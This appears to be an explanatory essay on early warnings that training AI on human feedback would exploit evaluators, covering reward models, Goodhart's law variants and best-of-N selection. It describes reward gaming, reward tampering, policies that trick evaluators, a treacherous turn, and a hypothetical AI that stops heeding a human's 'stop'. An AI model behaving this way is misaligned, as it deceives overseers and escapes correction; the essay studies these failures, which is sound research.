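# Early warnings that training AI on human feedback would exploit the evaluators (2014–2019)

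## Learning rewards from human judgement, and what makes a warning testable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour earns high predicted ratings. By 2023 this had become the main way of preparing large language models for release. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

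Between 2014 and 2019, when RLHF existed only in experiments or not at all, several researchers warned that training toward a high rating favours whatever produces that rating, including mistakes in it. The mistakes can come from the network that imitates people's choices or from the people themselves. The warnings vary a good deal in which of these failures they describe and how precisely. Some are precise enough to check against later experiments.

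### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system chooses actions or outputs using a rule called its policy. Each choice earns a number, the reward, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to favour choices that earned more. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that fits the formula but isn't what people wanted. Such a formula is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it.

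People can often recognise a good result that they could neither specify nor demonstrate. The obstacle is cost, since a learning algorithm may need thousands of hours of experience and nobody can sit and rate all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and let the policy learn from the predictions. Three processes ran side by side:

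1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, the evaluator. The evaluator marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
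3. The reward model's parameters shift to fit all the choices collected so far.

Learning from comparisons required little human feedback. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those the same algorithm trained with the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of the evaluator's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), but the scores drifted during training as evaluators got used to a changing policy.

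A comparison is only a choice, though, and the policy needs a number. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(A) for the reward model's total for clip A, summed over its time steps. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

Suppose clip A has a total of 3.2 and clip B a total of 2.2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The Elo rating system in chess converts a gap in points into a chance of winning on the same principle.

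Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer differences in reward from evaluators' choices. If evaluators picked A over B in 73 of 100 showings, the difference that best explains their choices is ln(73/27), almost exactly 1. In practice evaluators see most pairs only once, so the network has to generalise from one pair to others that resemble it. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the evaluator's choice. If the network predicted A with 73% probability, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for B adds 1.31.

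A careless click can produce a much larger loss. If the reward model puts A ahead by 10 points and the evaluator picks B by accident, the loss is about 10, and training adjusts the model to fit that mistake. To allow for such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random. This limits any predicted probability to 95% and the loss from a single contrary answer to about 3.

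The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 50 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself, and developers set the zero point by convention. The formula also assumes that each item has one score that holds in every pairing. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must beat C 88% of the time, even if no one compares the two. Human choices depart slightly from this assumption. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. They found that voters pick the stronger of two very similar models more often than single scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 model in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Reward models may inherit this distortion,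 but that is still a hypothesis. If they do, it would matter for comparisons between two samples from the same policy, which are a very common kind of training pair.

With text the procedure barely changes. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked evaluators to choose the best of four passages, which puts four terms in the denominator instead of two. They used 5,000 comparisons to teach a style and 60,000 to teach summarisation. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that the policy trained on

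R = r − β ln(π/ρ),

where π is the probability that the current policy gives a text and ρ the probability that the original language model gave it. If training has made a text about 22,000 times likelier, the logarithm is 10. With β at 0.1, the value they used for news articles, that text loses a full point, on a scale where one point is the standard deviation of rewards for the original model's output. Part of the purpose was to keep the text coherent. The other part was to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had learned, because its predictions deserve less trust elsewhere.

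Developers can use online feedback, where new human judgements keep correcting the reward model while the policy trains, or frozen feedback, where they finish the reward model first and leave it alone. Ziegler and colleagues found that online feedback made a difference for summaries but not for style. It was also hard to run, and they recommended working in batches instead. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this approach, which meant collecting a batch of comparisons, fitting the reward model, training the policy against it, and repeating if needed.

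### Three gaps between the reward and the goal

The number that drives training stands at some distance from what anybody wants. Write W for how good an output is by the lights of the people it is meant to serve, J for how good the evaluator judges it to be, M for the score that the reward model assigns when it runs as designed, and C for the number that actually reaches the training algorithm. As bookkeeping, and pretending that all four share a scale,

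C = W + (J − W) + (M − J) + (C − M).

Training raises C. The designers hope it does this by raising W, but an equal rise in any of the three bracketed terms raises C just as much.

The model gap, M − J, is the difference between the reward model and the evaluator's judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured it on ordinary outputs. The reward models predicted the choices of the evaluators who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other evaluators 69.6% of the time. Evaluators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (this figure is unrelated to the 73% worked out above). By this test, the reward models predict an evaluator's choices about as well as another evaluator does.

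The test is weaker than it looks because average accuracy barely reflects rare, large errors. If a reward model wildly overrated one output in a thousand, this flaw would lower its accuracy on random pairs by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But a search through 10,000 outputs for the highest score would find about ten of the overrated ones and rank them at the top.

J − W is the judgement gap, the difference between what the evaluator approves and what people want. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their evaluators and themselves, not to human values at large. But the gap would remain even if the evaluator and the user were the same person. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting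 the result for several hours. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training episode, so the trainer relies on whether the user seems happy on walking in, or whether any dirt is visible. A mess under the rug would lower the score on the real objective without affecting either signal.

The last bracket, C − M, is the computation gap, the difference between the reward as designed and the reward as a physical machine computes it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to come from an actual sensor or set of transistors, and that a system able to act broadly enough could interfere with them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a set of parameters. They distinguish the Θ that the designer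 intends from the Θ in the program running at a given moment, and nothing guarantees that the two stay equal.

The computation gap can arise without any interference by the policy. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, the evaluators judged as asked and the reward model learned correctly from their ratings, but a code change had accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The policy therefore trained toward whatever evaluators liked least. The same bug reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions had told evaluators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished.

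Each gap needs a different check. New ratings from the same evaluators can expose the model gap by showing where the reward model's scores differ from their judgements, but they cannot expose the judgement gap, because the evaluators themselves are mistaken. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to test a policy with the evaluators who trained it. Finding the judgement gap requires better information, more time or a different standard. Inspecting the code, sensors and data reveals the computation gap.

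Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, divided it into reward gaming, which exploits behaviours that the reward function wrongly scores as good, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. Gaming arises from the model gap and the judgement gap, and tampering mainly from the computation gap. The fit is imperfect because Leike and colleagues counted interference with the feedback data as tampering, and a policy that pressures or misleads an evaluator could count as either. They also described a problem that none of the three gaps covers, in which the reward is right but the policy still fails to learn the behaviour it rewards.

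### Who gave the warnings, and when

The main documents run as follows.

- 2014: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which later authors cite for the danger of giving a very capable system the wrong objective.
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, with its catalogue of causes of reward hacking.
- June 2017: the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, along with OpenAI's public account of it, which mentions policies that trick the evaluators.
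- May and October 2018: *AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei. Both propose ways to help evaluators judge work that is too hard for them unaided.
- November 2018: *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, and the research agenda of Leike and colleagues, which appeared within days of each other.
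- 17 March 2019: Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an online post about where training on easily measured goals could lead a whole society.
- August 2019: the analysis of reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues, which they revised in March 2021.
- September 2019: the language experiments of Ziegler and colleagues.

Some of the same researchers both gave the warnings and developed the method. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016, the 2017 paper that made the method popular, and the 2019 paper that applied it to language. John Schulman also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and he, Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper and then led the 2018 agenda, which lists many ways the method could fail.

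Most of these warnings came from researchers who were developing the methods themselves. Christiano and colleagues presented the 2017 method, which learns the objective from people, partly as an answer to earlier fears about hand-written objectives, citing both Bostrom and *Concrete Problems*. People who build a method are also the first to see it fail, and some of what now reads as foresight in these papers is closer to a record of failures they had already seen. They also had reason to believe the failures could be fixed, or they would have been working on something else. Even so, Leike and colleagues cautioned that their agenda was not guaranteed to succeed.

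Every document in the list is at least two years older than the first large deployment of language models trained on human feedback. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on the company's paid programming interface, after more than a year in beta. OpenAI said this was the first time it had used its alignment research in its product. The early beta models had learned only from written demonstrations, and the models that became the default were trained on the same human feedback data with a slightly different method from the published one.

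### Questions to put to a warning

A loosely worded warning from 2016 can seem to have predicted almost any misbehaviour by a chatbot. Amodei and colleagues complained that discussions of extreme scenarios tend to "lack precision", and they ended their discussion of each problem with experiments that someone could run. Six questions help to sort the warnings.

1. Does the author name a mechanism, meaning a series of steps that leads from the training procedure to the failure? "Search favours overrated outputs, because it selects on the rating" is a mechanism. "The system may behave unexpectedly" is not.
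2. Under what conditions should the failure appear? Leike and colleagues set down two assumptions on which their agenda rests: that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Anyone can go looking for tasks where the second assumption fails.
3. What could an observer see or measure? A falling game score qualifies, and so does a count of false statements. A loss of "real" alignment with no outward sign does not.
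4. Is there a direction, a size or a date? Few of the warnings give a size and almost none gives a date, but a direction is common and is worth something.
5. What result would count against the warning? If the author does not say, a fair reader has to work it out from the answers to the previous four questions, and sometimes cannot.
6. Had the failure already been seen? OpenAI's post of June 2017 describes a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A later warning that evaluators can be fooled by what the camera shows is a report of a known problem. It may still predict something new about how far the problem will spread.

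Two invented warnings, both dated January 2019, show how the questions apply. The vague one reads, "A system trained to please its evaluators will find ways to exploit them." The specific one reads, "Evaluators notice clumsy writing faster than factual errors. If a language model is trained to write summaries using 60,000 comparisons by paid evaluators, it will therefore win most comparisons against the untrained model, but fewer of its summaries will be accurate."

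The vague warning only hints at a mechanism. It sets no conditions, and "exploit" could cover nearly anything. No result could refute it, because a well-behaved system may not yet have found a way to exploit its evaluators. The sharp warning traces the failure to what evaluators check first, fixes the task and the amount of data, and predicts which way each of two measurable quantities will move, so steady or rising accuracy would refute it.

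Ziegler and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment and published the results that September. The first half of the sharp warning came true. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. The second half proved badly wrong. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy, and with training the number of accurate ones rose from 6 to 26 for the posts and from 6 to 29 for the articles. The samples are small and the researchers did the checking themselves, but these limitations are unlikely to account for such a large change.

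But the trained model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which is an easy way to be accurate. The evaluators had instructions to penalise errors but none about copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some evaluators were using copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The evaluators even preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people, 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the articles.

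The sharp warning was right that evaluators rely on whatever is quick to check, but wrong about what they would check and about the direction of the effect. The copying fit the vague warning, but a collapse in accuracy would have fit it equally well, so the vague warning's success counts for little.

Adding details to a forecast makes it less likely to be entirely right. A forecast with five independent details, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of being right in all of them. Christiano acknowledged this problem in *What failure looks like*: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." He meant that his scenes of collapse were illustrations, and that the worry would remain even if every one of them turned out wrong. That is a fair defence of a scenario, provided its underlying mechanism can be tested separately. Part of Christiano's mechanism is the claim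 that a policy which seeks influence would also score well on the training objective, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. An experiment can provide evidence about that claim before any catastrophe happens.

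## Four ways a proxy stops tracking its goal

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, describes an outcome but does not specify the mechanism. When a measure stops tracking its goal, the goal may keep improving more slowly than the measure, stop improving, or get worse. Someone training a policy against a reward model needs to know which is happening, because more training helps in the first case and does damage in the last.

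### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described one mechanism in *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital that dates from 2017 or earlier. He argued that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy U will in effect search for places where U exceeds the true value V. This can happen without any ill will, because the agent looks for high values of U, and U is unusually likely to be too high where it is highest.

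The argument starts from an auction in which every bidder makes an unbiased guess at what an item is worth. The winner is probably someone who guessed too high. Similarly, an agent that estimates the value of many actions and picks the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated that action. Yudkowsky's example has ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. Although no estimate is biased, the agent picks one of the bad five about 90% of the time, because the larger errors often push the estimate for a bad action above those for all the good ones.

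Yudkowsky argued that even if an AI treats its objective as an uncertain estimate and avoids actions it is unsure about, someone still has to define what it is estimating, and optimization will magnify any mistake in that definition too. Suppose the programmers define human values by reference to human brains. An early version of the AI has little information about brains, so when a person shouts "stop", it updates its estimate and changes course. A more advanced version scans a brain, calculates that feeding people heroin best satisfies the definition, and no longer treats the shouting as evidence. Similarly, online feedback protects people only as long as new judgements still change the objective.

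Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, gave a counterexample showing that it does not always apply. If U and V are positively correlated and normally distributed, picking the highest U is the best available way to get a high V, and it works rather well.

### Regressional: the goal falls short of the score

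Garrabrant then divided up the problem in a 2017 post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, and later that year in a taxonomy of four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) added subdivisions and simple formal models. Throughout, V stands for the goal and U for the proxy. In RLHF, U could be the reward model's score and V the real quality of the output.

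The regressional kind generalizes the counterexample. Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the model, the proxy U is the goal V plus noise X. Garrabrant's examples come from basketball, and MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the 2018 work, repeats them. Height helps in basketball, but the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

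Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. They contribute equally to U, so an item's expected V is half its U. An item with U = 4 has an expected V of 2, and the other 2 is luck. About one item in 430 has a U that high. Selecting the top one in 430 by V instead would give a V of at least 2.8. Selecting by the proxy therefore yields less V, on average, than the proxy score suggests and less than selecting by V directly.

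But the expected V never declines as U rises. Picking the item with the highest U out of 10 gives an average V of 1.1, compared with 2.3 out of 1,000 and 3.4 out of a million. In general, the expected V is U multiplied by Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]. This fraction is always positive, so more noise flattens the slope without reversing it.

Garrabrant called this by far the most benign of the four kinds and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and goal differ. He advised still choosing the option with the highest proxy value, but looking for a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. Anyone who also wants an unbiased estimate of V can take a second measurement with independent errors, which would average 2 for the items at U = 4. Machine learning researchers do much the same when they hold back test data.

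### Extremal: the pattern breaks at the edge

In the extremal kind, a proxy can stop tracking its goal at very high values because conditions there may differ from the ordinary ones in which people observed the correlation. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, would have struggled to play. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

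In Garrabrant's mathematical example, here with numbers added, U and V are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, except that no point can lie outside a disc of radius 5. For most of the range, the disc makes no difference, and an item's expected V is 0.8 times its U. But U² + V² cannot exceed 25, so an item with U = 4.8 can have a V of at most 1.4, and an item with U = 5 must have a V of 0.

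| U | Expected V, regressional case | Expected V, extremal case | Highest possible V, extremal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The extremal proxy is the better one for most of the range, and then it fails completely. Ordinary testing would not reveal the failure, because only about one point in 20,000 lies beyond the peak at U = 3.7. In a trial with a few hundred samples, V would appear to keep rising with U. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a more extreme example, in which U can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000 and V equals U except at U = 1,000, where V drops to 0. The correlation between U and V is 0.994, but choosing the highest U gives the lowest V.

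So Goodhart's law can hold both for a proxy that brings less progress toward the goal than expected and for one that causes harm. A warning based only on the law does not predict whether optimizing the proxy will advance the goal or set it back.

Manheim and Garrabrant found two routes to extremal failure. The first, model insufficiency, occurs when someone fits a relationship that is accurate enough on the available data and then selects for cases outside it. Suppose the goal is s − 0.01s³ for some setting s, and all the data have s between 0 and 2. The second term never exceeds 0.08 in that range, so increasing s appears to be a safe rule. But the goal peaks near s = 5.8, falls to zero at s = 10, and reaches −60 at s = 20. The second route, a change in regime, occurs when the relationship itself is different in the extreme region. For instance, the usual relationship between wind speed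 and height no longer holds above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

In general, Garrabrant advised picking an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads far outside the domain in which people learned the proxy. He suggested regularization and quantilization as ways to do this.

### Causal and adversarial: changing the system, and opponents who know the measure

The causal kind occurs only when someone intervenes to change the proxy, rather than choosing among existing cases as in the first two kinds. If the proxy U and the goal V correlate because V causes U, or because something else causes both, then raising U by some other means does not raise V. For example, a person who wants to be taller and notices that basketball players are tall might take up basketball, but playing would not make them taller.

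Manheim and Garrabrant described three versions. In the first, someone intervenes on a shared cause. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises scores on two different tests, and the two scores then correlate less than before. In the second, someone intervenes on a step between the goal and the measure, which breaks the link between them. In the third, someone sets the measure directly, as a teacher does by altering grades. All three can happen without a mistaken belief. A planner may know exactly how wind speed varies across a region and still make the forecast wrong by filling the region with windmills.

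The remedy is to choose among existing options by their proxy values, without acting to raise those values, or to work out the causal structure before acting. Picking the best of several finished texts counts as selection, but a policy that acts on the world to raise its own score is intervening.

Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal kind, and believed that most AI systems did not operate in settings where it would matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already discussed a fairly good example in 2016, systems that interfere with their own reward signal. An AI that overwrites its score does what the teacher does with the grades. In a later paper, *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish three causal structures and find that a system that learns without taking them into account can end up with its proxy and goal misaligned.

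The adversarial kind requires a second agent whose goal, W, competes with the true goal, V, for resources. If this agent knows that someone will select for the proxy, U, it gains by making high U coincide with high W. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height.

The 2018 paper gives a model in which the opponent achieves its goal, a high W, without altering the measure. The regulator's proxy is U = V + X, as before. The opponent selects first, favouring cases where the product W·X is high. This step alone doesn't favour high W, because X is negative as often as positive, and the product is also high when W and X are both very negative. But the opponent knows that the regulator will then keep only the cases with high U, and nearly all of those have a positive X. Among items with U = 4 in the standard normal example, X is negative only 0.2% of the time.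 When X is positive, a high product means a high W, so the regulator's selection leaves the cases the opponent wanted.

Manheim and Garrabrant put incentive schemes in a separate group. They named it after a story from colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In these schemes, the regulator creates the opponent's motive by offering the reward.

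Garrabrant's adversarial category includes the treacherous turn, Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and stops when it is strong. Here the goal V is doing what people want forever, the proxy U is doing what they want during training, and W is whatever the AI is after. Garrabrant offered few defences. Keeping the proxy secret may work against weak opponents. People could also choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that opponents have no room to influence the result, but Garrabrant said this was not a good plan.

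### What the taxonomy left out

The 2017 taxonomy and the 2018 paper discuss AI only in general terms, and neither mentions reward models trained on human feedback, although Christiano and colleagues had published their comparison method in June 2017. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that machine learning suffers extremal failures when developers use limited data or overly simple models, and that Goodhart effects are fundamental to aligning AI with a goal. Their account of model insufficiency still fits a reward model closely, because training the policy pushes it away from the behaviour the reward model learned from.

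*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, made three complaints. The adversarial category seemed too broad to be useful, since it grouped a company that inflates its earnings with an AI that tampers with its reward. The taxonomy also defined some kinds by statistics and another by agents, which makes it hard to show that the kinds do not overlap or that they cover everything. The critic later accepted this mixture as probably the best anyone could do, but still objected that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law at all, because an imperfect measure gives imperfect results but optimizing it does not make it any worse.

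Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already called the adversarial kind less clear than the others, and that a further paper had tried to sort out cases with several agents. On the regressional kind, both sides are partly right. In the standard normal example, U and V correlate at 0.71 over all items but at only 0.30 among the top 1% by U. U has therefore become a worse measure if a good measure is one that ranks the remaining candidates well. But one more point of U still predicts half a point more of V on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination of a disappearing correlation and a rising goal benign. They call the effect weak when the goal stays below its maximum, and strong when optimization drives it to its minimum.

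### Harm from proxies that leave something out

Researchers have since done a good deal of work on Yudkowsky's missing conditions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit things people value. In its model, the world has several attributes, people want more of each, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts.

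Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose also that none can fall below zero. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each attribute. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

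The starting point determines whether that counts as harm. Suppose the system starts with scores of 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. It can first use up spare capacity, which raises the total to about 19.5, then trade away diversity and well-being and finish at 14.1. If it starts with 1, 1, 5 and 5, a total of 12, it can climb to 20 and then fall to the same 14.1, which still leaves people better off than at the start.

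Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing a proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. It assumes, roughly, that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, a condition they call compactness. It also assumes that some attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Compactness is too weak because the omitted attribute may have a minimum that keeps it from falling far enough to cause a loss. It is also too strong, since it excludes every scale of value with a worst possible level, even though a proxy can do harm on such a scale. Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every state in which it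 reaches its minimum is worse than today. If this condition holds, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than when they began. In the recommender example, the best possible total with no diversity is 17.3, so the start at 18 meets the condition and the start at 12 does not. The result covers only the long run and does not show how soon the loss arrives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that people can avoid the loss by changing the proxy often enough and always including the attributes that matter most at the time. This supports collecting feedback throughout training rather than freezing it beforehand, but as Neth points out, it assumes that people can measure attributes they left out because they were hard to measure.

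Other results concern when a proxy is safe in principle. Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two of their theorems from 2022, one in corrected form. If the set of possible policies is large and continuous enough, the only unhackable proxies are trivial or equivalent to the true reward. If the set is finite, a useful unhackable proxy exists under mild conditions. The first theorem shows that some change in policy would raise any other proxy and lower the true reward, but not that training will make that change. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, come closer to a prediction. They derive from five axioms that any optimized AI, whether developers use RLHF or another method, will put too little effort into aspects of quality that its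 evaluation does not cover, though this shortfall need not mean a decline.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, link the harm to the agent's capability. They compare an agent that knows nothing, and so does little damage, with a very capable agent that rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary objective. They prove that when the second outcome is much worse than the first, a capable agent with a fixed proxy also does catastrophically badly unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their proxies include rewards that a network learns from human choices. Under the same conditions, an agent with suitably limited capability produces real gains. Because the theorem assumes a fixed objective, it applies most directly to a frozen reward model.

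### Harm from the way errors are distributed

A proxy can also count everything that matters and still contain errors. Whether it then does harm depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the proxy score U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. An item with an extremely high U has a high V, a high X, or both, and most such items will have the most likely combination. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, large deviations are so rare that two deviations of 2 standard deviations are about 55 times as likely as one of 4 and one of 0. Value and error therefore both contribute to an extremely high score. Some distributions have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much less rare. If X has a heavy-tailed distribution and V does not, the most likely cause of a very high score is a single enormous error, and the score gives almost no information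 about V.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases. When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2, stricter selection raises the expected V to 0.81, where it stays. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, the expected V rises and then falls back toward 0.5, its value without selection. For power-law errors, they suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can become counterproductive when selection is stricter than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

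*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller classification. They study best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They prove the following for a true value with an upper and a lower limit.

| Errors in the score | True value as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of true value | Rises toward the maximum |
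| Laplace (exponential in both directions), independent | Rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Returns to the average of a random pick |
| Normal, but most variable for one level of true value | Approaches that level, even if it is worse than a random pick |

The last row is the general form of Yudkowsky's ten-action example. Bad actions were selected there because the estimates of them varied so much, which did not require a heavy tail. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, selection ended up worse than random choice. Reward models in such simulations could still score reasonably well on an ordinary test, and one that failed ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

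*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the decline sets in if answers are simply right or wrong and both groups have normally distributed scores. Let right answers score d points higher on average, and let the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores exceed that of right answers' by g. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

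n = exp(d² / 2g²).

With d = 1, this happens at about 7 samples if g = 0.5 and about 3,000 if g = 0.25. Whether a developer ever encounters the problem therefore depends on a small difference in spread that nobody would notice in the average scores.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty Ziegler and colleagues used to keep a policy close to the original model may not protect against such errors if they are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy could leave 99% of its outputs unchanged and use the other 1% to produce errors of at least 1,000. Its average score would rise by about 10 and the average log-ratio in the penalty would be only about 0.15, but its outputs would be no better. If it instead produced errors of a million in one output out of 100,000, the gain would be the same and the log-ratio would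 fall to about 0.0003. By contrast, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection avoids this severe form of failure for a broad class of tails.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for ordinary text from a language model followed a roughly normal distribution. If errors were also independent of quality, their theorem would predict that true quality keeps rising, but earlier experiments had measured it falling. Their explanation is that the errors are not independent, because whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the output worse, though they could not say why.

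When a proxy's errors depend on the goal, the thickness of their tail is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which errors tend to be large exactly where V is small. Optimization then drives V to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from independent errors. Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the plainest case, a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them perfectly. Other errors are useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that training can stall for a very long time on mediocre outputs, and that it can reach good ones sooner if the proxy scores the mediocre ones too low.

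Gui and colleagues have some of the best evidence on how often real reward models fail in this way. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. In another test, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. None of the four reward models caused a clear decline when they were given both question and answer. When the researchers hid the question, the share of correct answers peaked at 4 samples for one reward model and had fallen by 6 percentage points by 256.

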